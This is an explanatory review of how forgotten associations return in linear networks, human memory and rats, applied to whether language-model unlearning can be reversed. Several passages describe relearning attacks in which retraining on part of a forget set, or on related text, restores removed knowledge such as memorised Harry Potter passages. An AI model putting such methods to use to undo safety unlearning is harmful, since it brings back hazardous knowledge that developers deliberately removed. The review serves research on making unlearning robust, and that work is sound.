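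e₁ − k·e₂, where k = (x₁·x₂)/|x₂|².

The number k expresses how much the two inputs overlap. If it is zero, relearning one association does nothing for the other.

If x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then k is 0.6. If forgetting adds v = (1, 0), the errors on the two associations are 1 and 0.6. Relearning the second reduces the error on the first to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so its squared error falls from 1 to 0.41. If forgetting adds v = (0, 1) instead, the first association has no error and the second has an error of 0.8. Relearning the second then gives the first an error of −0.48, so relearning one association can either partly restore the other or damage it.

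Relearning some associations is more likely to improve the others than to harm them, because a random change to the weights tends to push the outputs for overlapping inputs in the same direction. Stone and Jupp found that in a network with two weights, relearning one association had a 0.68 chance of improving the other, averaged over random pairs of associations and random directions of forgetting.

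The argument for larger sets is similar. Let the rows of a matrix X₁ be the inputs of the unpractised set. After forgetting, the squared error on this set, summed over its members, is |X₁v|². Gradient descent on the relearned set can change the weights only in directions that some combination of that set's inputs can produce. Let P₂ be the projection that picks out the part of v lying in those directions. To get every relearned association right, gradient descent has to remove all of this part, and it cannot touch the remainder, (I − P₂)v, where I is the identity matrix. The error on the unpractised set therefore goes from

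|X₁v|² to |X₁(I − P₂)v|².

These expressions hold for any particular v. To find the average gain, suppose that v is equally likely to point in any direction. The relearned inputs span n₂ of the n dimensions, where n₂ is the number of relearned associations, so projecting v onto them captures on average a fraction n₂/n of its squared length. Because the unpractised inputs are random too, their squared error falls by the same fraction. Stone and Jupp chose units in which the average error is 1 per association before relearning. The expected gain per unpractised association is then

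n₂/n.

In a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations is predicted to halve the error on the other 50. Simulations matched this prediction.

A network with two weights and one relearned association has the same average gain of 0.5, but individual results vary widely, and the unpractised association gets worse about a third of the time. Results for the larger network cluster around the average. Stone and Jupp derived a lower limit on the chance of improvement, which is about 90% for 100 weights. The chance approaches certainty as the network grows, provided that both sets grow with it.

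Spare weights weaken the effect. If a network with 100 weights learns 100 associations and relearns 90, the expected gain is 0.9, but with 1,000 weights it is only 0.09. Stone and Jupp suggest that the brain might benefit from removing inactive connections for this reason. The formula implies that retraining a language model with billions of weights on a few hundred facts should restore practically nothing. But the formula assumes that the inputs have nothing in common on average. Hinton and Plaut's strings of zeros and ones had much more in common, as do questions about the same topic.

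Free-lunch learning differs from generalisation, in which a learner works out new answers from a pattern. Stone and Jupp's associations are random, so no pattern connects them, and the gain depends on the network having learned the unpractised ones earlier. They also proved that learning a new random set is expected to restore less than relearning part of the old one, which matches the keyboard control. Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that even unrelated training can produce some recovery. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998), by Atkins and Jaap Murre, also reports recovery without generalisation, in networks with hidden layers. The more a network recovered, the further its weights had moved back towards the values they had after the original learning.

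### When the weights shrink

In 2008, Stone and Jupp reversed their result from a year earlier by changing only how the network forgot. They multiplied every weight by the same number, such as 0.5, instead of adding random noise. Relearning part of the set then made the network's performance on the rest worse on average.

Shrinking the weights shrinks every output by the same factor. If the correct output for an unpractised association is d, the network produces r·d, an error of (1 − r)·d. Relearning the other set adds (1 − r)·P₂w₀ to the weights. This addition depends only on the relearned associations, because P₂w₀ is the smallest weight vector that gives the right outputs for them alone. It therefore adds (1 − r)·z to the output for an unpractised association, where z is in effect a random number.

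Before relearning, the average squared error was (1 − r)² times the average of d². After relearning, it is (1 − r)² times the sum of the averages of d² and z². The random additions increase the error because they cannot cancel the old error on average. In the simulations, which again used 100 weights and 50 relearned associations, both averages are about 1, so relearning adds about (1 − r)² to the average squared error per unpractised association. If the weights shrink to half their size, the error rises from about 0.25 to 0.5. Relearning only ten associations would add less error, because the average of z² would then be about 0.11.

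In a University of St Andrews press release, Jupp attributes the difference between the two results to how the associations were forgotten, since the learning and relearning are the same. Noise causes related errors in overlapping associations, so correcting some tends to correct others. When weights shrink, each association's error depends on its own target, so correcting one doesn't reliably correct the others.

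Nobody knows whether forgetting in the brain is closer to decay or to drift. Strengthened connections between nerve cells often decay, but some remain stable for as long as a year, with slight fluctuations. Stone and Jupp suggest that evolution may have favoured drift because it lets relearning part of a set recover the rest, although drift tends to strengthen connections over time and therefore uses more energy. The two processes could in principle explain why human studies disagree, but the studies also used different materials and tests, which Stone and Jupp offer as a possible reason.

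### Which kind of forgetting is unlearning?

According to the mathematics, retraining an unlearned model on part of the forget set should help restore the rest if unlearning resembles adding random noise to the weights, but should do harm if it resembles shrinking them uniformly.

Real unlearning updates neither scatter the weights at random nor shrink them all by one factor. Gradient ascent and NPO calculate each update from the forget set, so its direction depends on the facts that developers want to remove. Training on the retain set further restricts the direction by counteracting changes that would damage other knowledge. RMU uses a random vector as a target for hidden states, not as a change to the weights.

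The formula for the first association's error after relearning the second, e₁ − k·e₂, applies however the errors arose, including through unlearning. Relearning one fact helps another when their inputs overlap and unlearning has pushed both outputs in the same direction. For example, if the inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), k is 0.5. The shared first number might represent that both questions are about invented authors. If unlearning lowers both outputs by 1, relearning the second fact reduces the first one's error from −1 to −0.5. If unlearning lowers the first output by 1 but raises the second by 1, relearning the second fact worsens the first one's error from −1 to −1.5.

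Most unlearning methods train the model in the same way on every item in the forget set. They make every true answer less probable, train the model to refuse every question, or steer its representation of every text towards one vector. If the questions also have a subject or format in common, the network can do much of this by changing something it uses for all of them, and retraining on a few may reverse that change. Partial relearning would then restore much of the rest, even though Stone and Jupp's formula for random noise predicts almost no gain in such a large network.

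Varying the number of relearned facts could help distinguish the two explanations. Under random noise, recovery of the other facts grows steadily with the number relearned. If unlearning has instead blocked all the facts with one common obstacle, relearning the first few should restore most of what will return, and relearning more should add little.

These results come from a linear network, and Stone and Jupp caution that they may not hold for some nonlinear networks. A language model is highly nonlinear, so only experiments can show how it behaves.

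### Tests on language models

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, so that retraining on some would not reveal the others. For knowledge that came from pretraining (a model's long initial training on general text), retraining restored accuracy on the tested facts to 88% of its level before unlearning.

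That figure needs adjusting for guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. If a model originally scored 80% on four-option questions, regaining 88% of that score would bring it to about 70%. Guessing would produce a score of 25% on average, so the model would have recovered about 45 of the original 55 percentage points above chance, or roughly 83%.

The result shows that much of the knowledge had survived, but not that the weights had returned to their old values. The methods, which included GradDiff, RMU and training on incorrect answers, all make true answers about the forget set less probable. Retraining on some of the facts may have taught the model to answer such questions properly again, allowing it to use the knowledge that remained.

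Some of a model's improvement on untrained questions can also come from patterns in the test, as Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 showed. Deeb and Roger limited this problem by choosing unconnected facts, but running the same retraining on a reference model would show how large it is.

Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays of invented people, chosen at random so that nobody could infer one from another. The model first had to learn these through fine-tuning. Partial relearning restored less of this knowledge than of knowledge from pretraining, and the researchers warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. The warning also applies to TOFU, which uses fine-tuned facts too, so a method that does well on it may do less well at removing knowledge learned in pretraining.

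In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained models on related text instead of part of the forget set. After a model had unlearned passages from the Harry Potter books, they trained it on general encyclopedia-style information about the series. It then began to reproduce memorised passages from the books word for word again. This information did not contain those passages, so the model could hardly have learned their wording from it.

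A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the pair. When they retrained it on text that contained "Anthony" but not "Mark", it started producing the pair again. This worked better the more often the pair had occurred in the original lists. The retraining strengthened one half of the association, and a strong enough link brought back the other half. Stone and Jupp's random associations have no such direct links, so this recovery is more like a cue retrieving its partner than the free-lunch effect they proved.

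Both papers tested methods current in 2024. Researchers have since looked more closely at what the retraining data and the forget set need to have in common. The effect of sentence structure in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* fits the idea that unlearning often acts on something the texts share.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried to avoid acting on these shared features. Before each unlearning update, their method finds the components that the model's hidden states and gradients share across texts and removes them from the calculation, so the update mainly affects what is specific to each fact. On the WMDP benchmark with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy after retraining was far lower than with the strongest competing method, and there was little damage to general performance. In the two-association formula, the method reduces k for the part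 of the network it changes, so relearning one fact restores less of the others.

Adding noise can also make unlearning harder to reverse, which may seem surprising given Stone and Jupp's 2007 result. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. The trained model's behaviour changed as intended, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the old abilities back. In a different procedure, they added noise to the weights of a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy resisted relearning better, and at the strongest setting it did as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data.

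The linear network suggests why these results need not conflict. Relearning removes only the fraction n₂/n of random damage, so noise guarantees a large free-lunch effect only if the number of relearned facts is large compared with the number of weights. However, Lee and colleagues retrained their models on the kind of material they had removed, so their tests are more relevant to savings than to free-lunch learning.

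None of these experiments fully distinguishes the return of old associations from the removal of a shared obstacle. Nelson's method of rearranging pairs could help do so here too. After a model has unlearned the birthplaces of 200 invented authors, developers could train one copy on the true birthplaces of 100 of them and another copy on swapped birthplaces for the same 100, then test both on the other 100.

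If both copies recovered the remaining birthplaces equally well, practice at answering such questions would be enough to bring them back, whether or not the retraining data was true. If retraining on the true birthplaces restored more than retraining on the swapped ones, the difference would reflect the old associations, much as relearning the old keyboard restored more than learning something new. A reference model that had never encountered the authors should gain only lucky guesses from either version, and any improvement it showed would have to be subtracted from both scores.

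## Forgotten material that returns without being retrained

Relearning part of a set can bring back the rest, but some memories return without any relearning. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. Ivan Pavlov saw it in dogs whose response to a signal for food stopped and then reappeared after a rest. Fear can return in the same way. A comparable effect in language models would matter to developers, who might remove facts from a model and unintentionally restore them later by fine-tuning it for an unrelated task.

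### Displaced word lists

Much of the human evidence comes from experiments with word pairs. People learn a list that pairs, for example, "window" with "apple", and then a second list that pairs "window" with "tiger". Soon afterwards, they recall fewer words from the first list than people who learned only that list. In 1954, Briggs showed people the cue words at various points during and after learning and asked for the first response that came to mind. *A Model for Interference and Forgetting* (Mensink and Raaijmakers, 1988) reports that people gave more first-list responses the longer they waited after learning the second list.

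That test measures which of two responses is stronger, so people could have given "apple" more often just because "tiger" was fading. Later experimenters therefore asked for both responses, without time pressure. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) distinguishes two possible results. In absolute recovery, people recall more of the first list after a delay than they did before it. In relative recovery, they merely forget less over the delay than people who learned a single list. Of the twelve such experiments that Delprato cites, five found absolute recovery, over intervals from 16 minutes to 48 hours, though one of these found it only after sleep. Two found only relative recovery, and five found no clear sign of either.

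Postman, Stark and Fraser obtained absolute recovery in 1968 using three lists with the same cues. People tested after 20 minutes recalled more words from the first list than other people tested after two minutes, about as many from the second, and fewer from the third. But they concluded from a review of earlier work that recovery occurs only in specific circumstances.

Some apparent recovery could come from trying to remember rather than from the passage of time. In Delprato's own experiment, people learned two lists of eight pairs and then spent seven minutes either on an unrelated task or trying to recall the first list without being told whether they were right. Those who did the unrelated task did no better or worse on a final test than people tested at once. Trying to recall the list improved performance, though not for people who had learned only one list. But attempts at recall cannot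 explain all recovery, because Mark Wheeler reported in 1995 that recall improved over time in people who had taken no tests in between.

One early explanation, which Melton and Irwin proposed in 1940 and called "unlearning", was that learning the second list weakens the associations in the first. Other psychologists compared it to extinction, after which responses often return. Mensink and Raaijmakers built a model that produces recovery without this weakening. In their model, a person's mental context consists of many elements. Only some are active at a time, and the active set changes gradually. Each memory includes the elements that were active during study. The more of these are active again at the test, the more strongly the context cues that memory.

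Immediately after people study the second list, the context closely resembles the one in which they learned "tiger", so that word has an advantage. This advantage fades as the context drifts. Suppose the chance of "apple" coming to mind is its strength divided by the combined strength of both words. If the strengths are 2 for "apple" and 8 for "tiger", the chance is 20%. If the strengths later fall to 1.8 and 2.7, the chance rises to 40%, so "apple" comes to mind twice as often even though the memory of it is weaker.

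In the model, people must also reconstruct the word once its memory comes to mind, which becomes harder as the memory weakens. Recall of "apple" therefore rises only if it gains more from the fading of its rival than it loses through ordinary forgetting. For some settings, the model predicts a slight fall followed by a larger rise, so an experimenter who tests at only two times could see no change. This could explain why the experiments disagree. However, Mensink and Raaijmakers generated predictions for five delays and picked two that resembled the results of Postman and colleagues, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

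### A fast process that hides a slow one

Recovery has been easier to predict in experiments on movement. In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) asked 14 people to reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm. The arm pushed their hands sideways, with more force the faster they moved, and they gradually learned to push back. The experimenters then reversed the force for 15 reaches, which was enough to cancel what people had learned. Finally, the arm kept every reach on a straight line, so people made almost no errors, and the experimenters measured how hard they pushed sideways.

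At first, participants hardly pushed, or pushed in the direction they had learned last. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches, they started pushing in the direction they had learned first, and then that push faded too. This happened whichever direction they learned first.

Smith and colleagues explain this with two learning processes that run at different rates. Let p be the robot's push, which is 1 at first and −1 after the reversal, and let x be how much of it the person compensates for. The error is e = p − x. The compensation is the sum of a fast part and a slow part, x = x_f + x_s, and each part changes after every reach n:

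x_f(n+1) = A_f·x_f(n) + B_f·e(n)

x_s(n+1) = A_s·x_s(n) + B_s·e(n)

A is the fraction a process retains from one reach to the next, and B is how strongly it responds to an error. The best-fitting values were A_f = 0.59 and B_f = 0.21 for the fast process, and A_s = 0.992 and B_s = 0.02 for the slow one.

With these values, long training brings the fast part to 0.13 and the slow part to 0.62, a total of 0.75. On the first reach after the reversal, the error is −1 − 0.75 = −1.75. The fast part becomes 0.59 × 0.13 − 0.21 × 1.75 = −0.29, while the slow part drops only to 0.992 × 0.62 − 0.02 × 1.75 = 0.58. Continuing in this way gives the following run:

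| Stage | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| After 1 reversed reach | −0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| After 4 reversed reaches | −0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| After 1 reach without error | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After 8 reaches without error | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| After 50 reaches without error | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

After four reversed reaches, the two parts cancel, and an observer would see no trace of the original learning. When errors then stop, the fast part loses 41% of its size with each reach and the slow part only 0.8%, so the slow part soon becomes visible in the reaches. The people in the experiment made 15 reversed reaches, which would have shrunk the slow part further, and their rebound was indeed small.

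A model with a single process predicts no rebound. The two-rate model also explains savings, because the slow part is still at 0.50 when relearning begins, but it does not identify the two processes. Smith and colleagues point out that the processes could work side by side, or the fast one could train the slow one, and that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these arrangements. In a study of 16 people, *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* (2023) links the fast process to deliberate aiming, which can mask slower, unconscious learning. The model in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) can produce recovery in two ways.

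What people do may weaken motor memories more than the passing of time does. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which a pause of up to an hour changed these memories little, whereas movements without feedback weakened them considerably.

### Unrelated training in place of delay

A language model's weights don't change unless someone trains it. After a year on a disk, the model gives the same probabilities for the same question. Nothing in it drifts like mental context or decays like the fast process. A different prompt might retrieve a lost fact, but that would be a change in the cue, not in the memory. Only further training can do what delay does in people, and this training must neither contain nor imply the forgotten material.

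Hinton and Plaut's network closely resembled the two-rate model, because its fast weights shrank after every update and uncovered what the slow weights held. Language models normally lack this second set of weights. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, argued that even an ordinary network could improve on a forgotten task while being trained on something unrelated. The title refers to a student who has forgotten some French and learns to ride a unicycle the day before the exam. Harvey and Stone warn readers not to take this analogy literally.

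Harvey and Stone's argument is geometrical. The weights of a network are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Let A be the point at which the network performs the old task perfectly, and B the point to which forgetting moves it. B lies on a sphere centred on A, or a hypersphere if there are more than three dimensions. Training on an unrelated task then moves the weights from B towards a new point, C. If the straight line from B to C passes through the inside of the sphere, the weights at first move closer to A. Harvey and Stone assume that the network's performance on the old task then improves.

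The line misses the inside of the sphere only if C is outside it and B is on the part of the surface facing C. This part covers every direction from A within an angle θ of the direction to C, where cos θ = r/d. If d is five times r and B is a random point on the surface, the probability that the line misses is 44% in two dimensions, 40% in three and about 2% in a hundred.

A little algebra shows why. Measure positions from A, and let b and c be the vectors to B and C. Moving a small fraction t of the way from B to C changes the squared distance from A by about

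−2t·(r² − b·c).

The weights therefore move closer to A whenever b·c is less than r². Two independent directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes b·c small. Moving the weights towards almost any goal takes them away from B, which undoes a little of the forgetting.

The same geometry implies that the benefit is small and brief. If b and c are exactly perpendicular and d is five times r, the weights are closest to A after 1/26 of the journey, when they are only 2% closer than at the start. After 1/13, they are back at their starting distance from A, and then they move farther away.

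Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on a network with 100 hidden units that had learned 100 pairs of random ten-digit strings. They disturbed its weights either by training it on five new pairs or by adding random numbers of a similar overall size. They then trained it on another five pairs and measured its performance on the original 100. After the disturbance from new learning, 241 of 380 runs (63%) showed an improvement after one pass through the five pairs, but the share fell below half after the fifth pass. After the random disturbance, 248 runs (65%) improved, and more than half remained better throughout the 50 passes.

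These proportions are well below the near certainty that the geometry predicts. Training rarely follows a straight line, and many sets of weights can solve the new task, so training may lead to a nearby set instead of a random one. The 380 runs also combined the same 20 small sets of pairs in different orders, so they are less informative than 380 separate experiments. Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that the new training might just make the network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce the average error without restoring any particular association.

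The geometry alone gives developers little reason to worry. Unlearning does not change weights at random, and moving 2% closer to the original weights would seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one. A large recovery would need some process that brings many old memories back at once.

### Old facts that return while a model learns new ones

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found such a process. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people until it had learned every fact. The biographies gave six facts about each person, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, they randomly divided the possible answers into two halves, called red and blue here. Half of the people had only red answers, and the other half had only blue ones.

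They then trained the model on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again. When the new people had answers of both colours, the model forgot the old facts slowly and steadily. When all the new answers were blue, recall of the old blue facts fell little at first, but recall of the old red facts dropped to 12% within about 50 training steps. Recall of the red facts then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and finally declined slowly. In a second transformer, which had an extra type of layer that standard language models also have, recall of the red facts fell to 53%, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%.

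The first model still retained the red facts after its accuracy on them collapsed. At the lowest point, it gave the right answer for only 12% of them, but in 86% of cases it still ranked the right answer above every other red answer. For someone born in a red city, for example, it would name a blue city but rank the true birthplace highest among the red cities.

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a network with two layers. The input for fact i is the vector

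k_i = √α·μ + √(1−α)·e_i,

where μ is the same for every fact, e_i is a random direction that belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the inputs overlap. In the biographies, the common part corresponds to the wording of all questions about birthplaces, and the specific part to a person's name. The first layer turns the input into a hidden state. A normalisation step rescales this to a fixed length, as similar steps do throughout a transformer, and the second layer computes the probability of each answer.

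The collapse happens because the facts have overlapping inputs, so correcting one also changes the network's response to the others, as in Stone and Jupp's linear network. At the start, the network spreads its predictions for the new people over both colours, although every right answer is blue. The corrections therefore all push towards blue, shifting the hidden states of old and new facts in the same direction. This shared push affects every hidden state with weight α, whereas the correction for a single new fact affects its own hidden state with weight only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared push had 64 times the weight. As a result, the network learns that the new answers are blue long before it learns which blue answer belongs to each person.

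Recovery depends on normalisation. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies one person has length 3, and a shared shift of length 4 develops at right angles to it. The total length is then 5, so rescaling it to 1 gives the individual part a length of 0.6, instead of the 1 it would have without the shift. Early on, weakening the individual parts helps with the new people, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right answers, weakening them does harm, so training reduces the shift. The old facts have the same shift, so removing it makes them accessible again.

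For a shift of size s and individual parts of length σ, Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = c·(σ·g_shared − s·g_individual),

where c is always positive. The first margin, g_shared, measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers for the new people over the network's current guesses, and g_individual measures the same for the individual parts. At first g_shared is positive and g_individual is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. When all the guesses have become blue, the shared direction has nothing more to offer and g_shared is close to zero. The shift starts to shrink when g_individual turns positive. Without normalisation the second term disappears, and in simulations without it the red facts never came back.

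Erosion, by contrast, happens because the specific parts of any two inputs overlap slightly and at random, so every new fact also moves each old hidden state a little in a direction of its own. Nothing reverses these movements, so they add up. When the small network got a red fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar input twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

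Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the shared part of the weight change. When recall was lowest, this raised the small network's recall of red facts from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall only from 55% to 91%, because erosion had set in. In a test similar to the free-lunch learning experiments, they also kept training the network on 16 of the 128 red facts alongside the new ones. The lowest recall of the other red facts was then 50% instead of 17%, but their final recall was only 62% instead of 54%. The continued training counteracted the shared shift but did little about the erosion.

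The timing of the transformer's lowest point follows how many of the new facts it has learned, not the number of training steps. The lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then.

The curve looks like the rebound in reaching, but the two processes differ. In people, the fast process decays even without errors to learn from. In the network, errors on the new facts drive the removal of the shift, so the removal stops when those errors disappear. Holding errors at zero would therefore separate the two explanations. People rebounded under this condition, whereas the network would practically stop changing.

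### Predictable facts and a larger model

Palit and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had learned its facts from ordinary text. They followed 422 of these facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. They trained one copy of the model on 250 invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and another on real but little-known products and their manufacturers. The new answers did not overlap with the old ones.

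| New facts | Old facts recalled before training | Old facts recalled at step 80 | Old facts recalled at step 400 | New facts recalled at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 87% | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| Real products | 87% | 73% | 55% | 100% |

With the invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, but by step 400 it had regained only about a sixth of the loss. With the products, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new one.

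Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable the answers are. An invented name gives no clue to its owner's employer. A product's name often narrows down who makes it, since a car, for example, must come from a car company. The shared direction therefore remains useful to the model for choosing among the new answers. In the equation, the shift stops changing when

s = σ·g_shared / g_individual.

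For arbitrary facts, g_shared falls to about zero, and the shift shrinks towards zero with it. For predictable facts, g_shared stays positive, so part of the shift remains permanently.

Most of the old facts had nevertheless survived. When Palit and colleagues removed the largest single component of the change in each set of weights, recall at step 400 rose from 55% to 79% in the model trained on products. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts to 66%. When the unedited model had reached 66% on the new facts during training, it recalled only 72% of the old ones, so the edit did more than reverse part of the training. Palit and colleagues caution that they studied only one pretrained model, and that the products and the invented people differ in other ways besides predictability.

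### Unrelated training after unlearning

None of those models had undergone unlearning. They lost old facts as a side effect of learning new ones, whereas an unlearning method deliberately lowers the probability of chosen answers. Unlearning could still produce a shared shift, for instance by training a model to refuse every question about a topic. But later training would be expected to remove that shift only if it interfered with the new task, which it might easily not do.

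Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested unlearning in networks small enough for researchers to read what they had learned directly from the weights. The networks learned to recognise logical formulas made of several clauses, each of which is true when, say, four specific inputs are on. The researchers made the networks unlearn one clause, then trained them for up to 60 passes on examples of the other clauses. They counted the unlearned clause as recovered when a network recognised it in 80% of cases.

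The study compared gradient ascent, the task vector method and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the unwanted clause.

| Method | Runs that recovered the clause from training on other clauses | Median passes needed | Median passes when retrained on the lost clause |
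|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 7 |
| Task vector | 83% | 14 | 10 |
| Distillation | 0% | – | 17 |

The distilled networks resemble a retrained reference model because their training left out the unwanted clause. None of them learned it from examples of the other clauses, so those examples probably did not reveal it, and the other networks must have kept some memory of it. The control is imperfect because the distilled networks also failed to reach 80% when the training data included the unwanted clause along with the others, so they may have been unusually slow to learn anything new.

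The weights support the idea of a surviving memory. Gradient ascent and the task vector method had hardly changed the pattern of weights that encoded the clause, while the distilled networks had an entirely different one. During the later training, the weights moved almost exactly along the line on which unlearning had moved them. For a clause with four inputs, on average about 42% of the length of a random change would have been along that line, but the measured averages were above 90%. This measure does not distinguish movement back from movement further away, but the recovery suggests that the weights moved back. Under Harvey and Stone's geometry, the movement would be mostly sideways, so Kodama and colleagues favour another explanation, in which clauses that share parts of the network can pull those parts back towards their original state.

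For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*. Klochkov made a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights unlearn a set of BBC news articles, using a method that keeps the model close to a running average of its own earlier versions. The model then trained on a general collection of instructions and answers, which was unlikely to contain anything from the articles. The scores below measure overlap with the true text, except for MMLU, which is the percentage of correct answers:

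| Test | Original | Unlearned | After unrelated training | Trained without the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
| Word-for-word recall of these articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | – |

The model regained about three quarters of what it had lost on questions about the forgotten articles. Its MMLU score also returned to the original level, so part of this recovery may come from a general improvement at answering questions. That cannot explain all of it, because the unlearned model was still almost as good as the original at questions about retained articles. Its difficulty was largely specific to the forgotten ones. The recovered model scored 58.1, while a model that had never seen the forgotten articles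 scored only 33.1. Klochkov did not give the latter the same instruction training, which might have raised its score somewhat, but it would have needed to gain 25 points to catch up.

Word-for-word recall, by contrast, regained only 2 of the 44 points it had lost. The instruction data trained the model to answer questions, which it could do well without being able to continue a news article in its original words. On Palit and colleagues' account, later training removes an obstacle only when the obstacle hinders that training, so answers should return but exact wording should not. Klochkov's result fits this prediction, but results from one kind of training data cannot confirm the explanation. Training another copy of the unlearned model on code would be a better test, because code gives a model little practice at answering questions about the news. If the account is right, far fewer of the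 forgotten answers should return.

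## Extinction and the return of fear

Klochkov set out to suppress particular answers, and later training on something else brought many of them back. Psychologists have studied a similar sequence in animals for about a century. For example, an experimenter pairs a tone with a mild electric shock until a rat fears the tone, then repeatedly plays the tone without the shock. The rat's fear declines, which psychologists call extinction. Exposure therapy for phobias follows the same principle.

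*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews several ways in which a rat's fear of a tone returns after extinction without new pairings of tone and shock. The fear could not return in these ways if extinction erased what the rat had learned.

### Four ways in which fear returns

The first way is the spontaneous recovery that Pavlov saw in his dogs. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes a later experiment in which rats spent up to 14 days in their home cages after extinction. The longer they waited, the more they feared the tone.

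In renewal, the fear returns when the rat hears the tone in a different place from the one where extinction happened. In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the rat a few shocks without the tone, and the rat then fears the tone again.

The fourth way is reacquisition, in which the experimenter pairs the tone with the shock again. Relearning can be very fast, which is a form of savings. Rabbits, for example, relearned to blink at an extinguished signal faster than other rabbits learned to blink at a new one. But Bouton reports that rats sometimes relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it, especially after many extinction trials, and that this can happen even when other tests show the original learning survived.

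### Renewal in a second box

Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, trained 16 rats to press a lever for food in two boxes with different floors, walls and smells. In one of the boxes, they switched off the lights for a minute at a time and ended each dark period with a shock. They did this 12 times over three days. Frightened rats stop pressing, so Bouton and Ricker measured fear with a suppression ratio,

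a/(a + b),

where a is the number of presses during the dark minute and b is the number in the minute before it. A ratio of 0.5 means no fear, and zero means that the rat stopped pressing altogether. On the last pairing, the average was 0.15.

The rats then went through 32 dark periods without shocks in the same box, and by the end their ratio was not significantly different from 0.5. Every day they also spent an equal amount of time in the other box, where the lights stayed on. Finally, Bouton and Ricker switched off the lights four times in each box. The rats showed significantly more fear in the second box, where they had never received a shock.

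In many renewal experiments, the animal returns to the place where it received the shocks, which might remind it of them. The second box could not have reminded the rats of the shocks. Their fear came back because they had left the place where they had learned that darkness was safe.

Long extinction does not prevent renewal. Bouton cites an experiment with eight pairings followed by 84 extinction trials. The rats lost their fear after about 20 of these trials, but it returned when they were put back in the original box. In another experiment, 100 extinction trials gave no more protection against renewal than 20. However, *Sex differences in the immediate extinction deficit and renewal of extinguished fear* reports renewal in male rats but not in females, whereas all 16 of Bouton and Ricker's rats were female.

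### Reinstatement after shocks alone

Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth described reinstatement of fear in 1975. In *The erasure of reinstated fear* (1977), Rescorla and Cunningham tested whether they could undo it. They taught rats to fear both a tone and a flashing light, using ten shocks for each, and then extinguished the fear of the tone. Seven of the 32 rats remained much more fearful than the rest, so the experiment continued with the other 25.

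Two groups then received four more shocks, each after the light and none after the tone. A third group received no shocks. The next day, all the rats heard the tone, but one of the shocked groups first saw the light four times without a shock. The suppression ratios on the first tone were as follows:

| Treatment after extinction of the tone | Suppression ratio |
|---|---|
| No more shocks | 0.46 |
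| Four shocks after the light | 0.13 |
| Four shocks after the light, then four lights without shocks | 0.42 |

The shocks restored the fear of the tone, and the harmless lights removed it again. In a separate experiment, shocks without a signal also restored the fear, lowering the ratio from 0.44 to 0.18. A light that the rats had never learned to fear did not remove the fear of the tone.

Rescorla and Cunningham concluded that extinction weakens both the link between tone and shock and the animal's memory of the shock itself. On this view, new shocks refresh the memory of the shock, and a frightening signal without a shock weakens it again. They doubted that the rats had merely come to fear the box, because the rats pressed the lever at a normal rate until the tone began.

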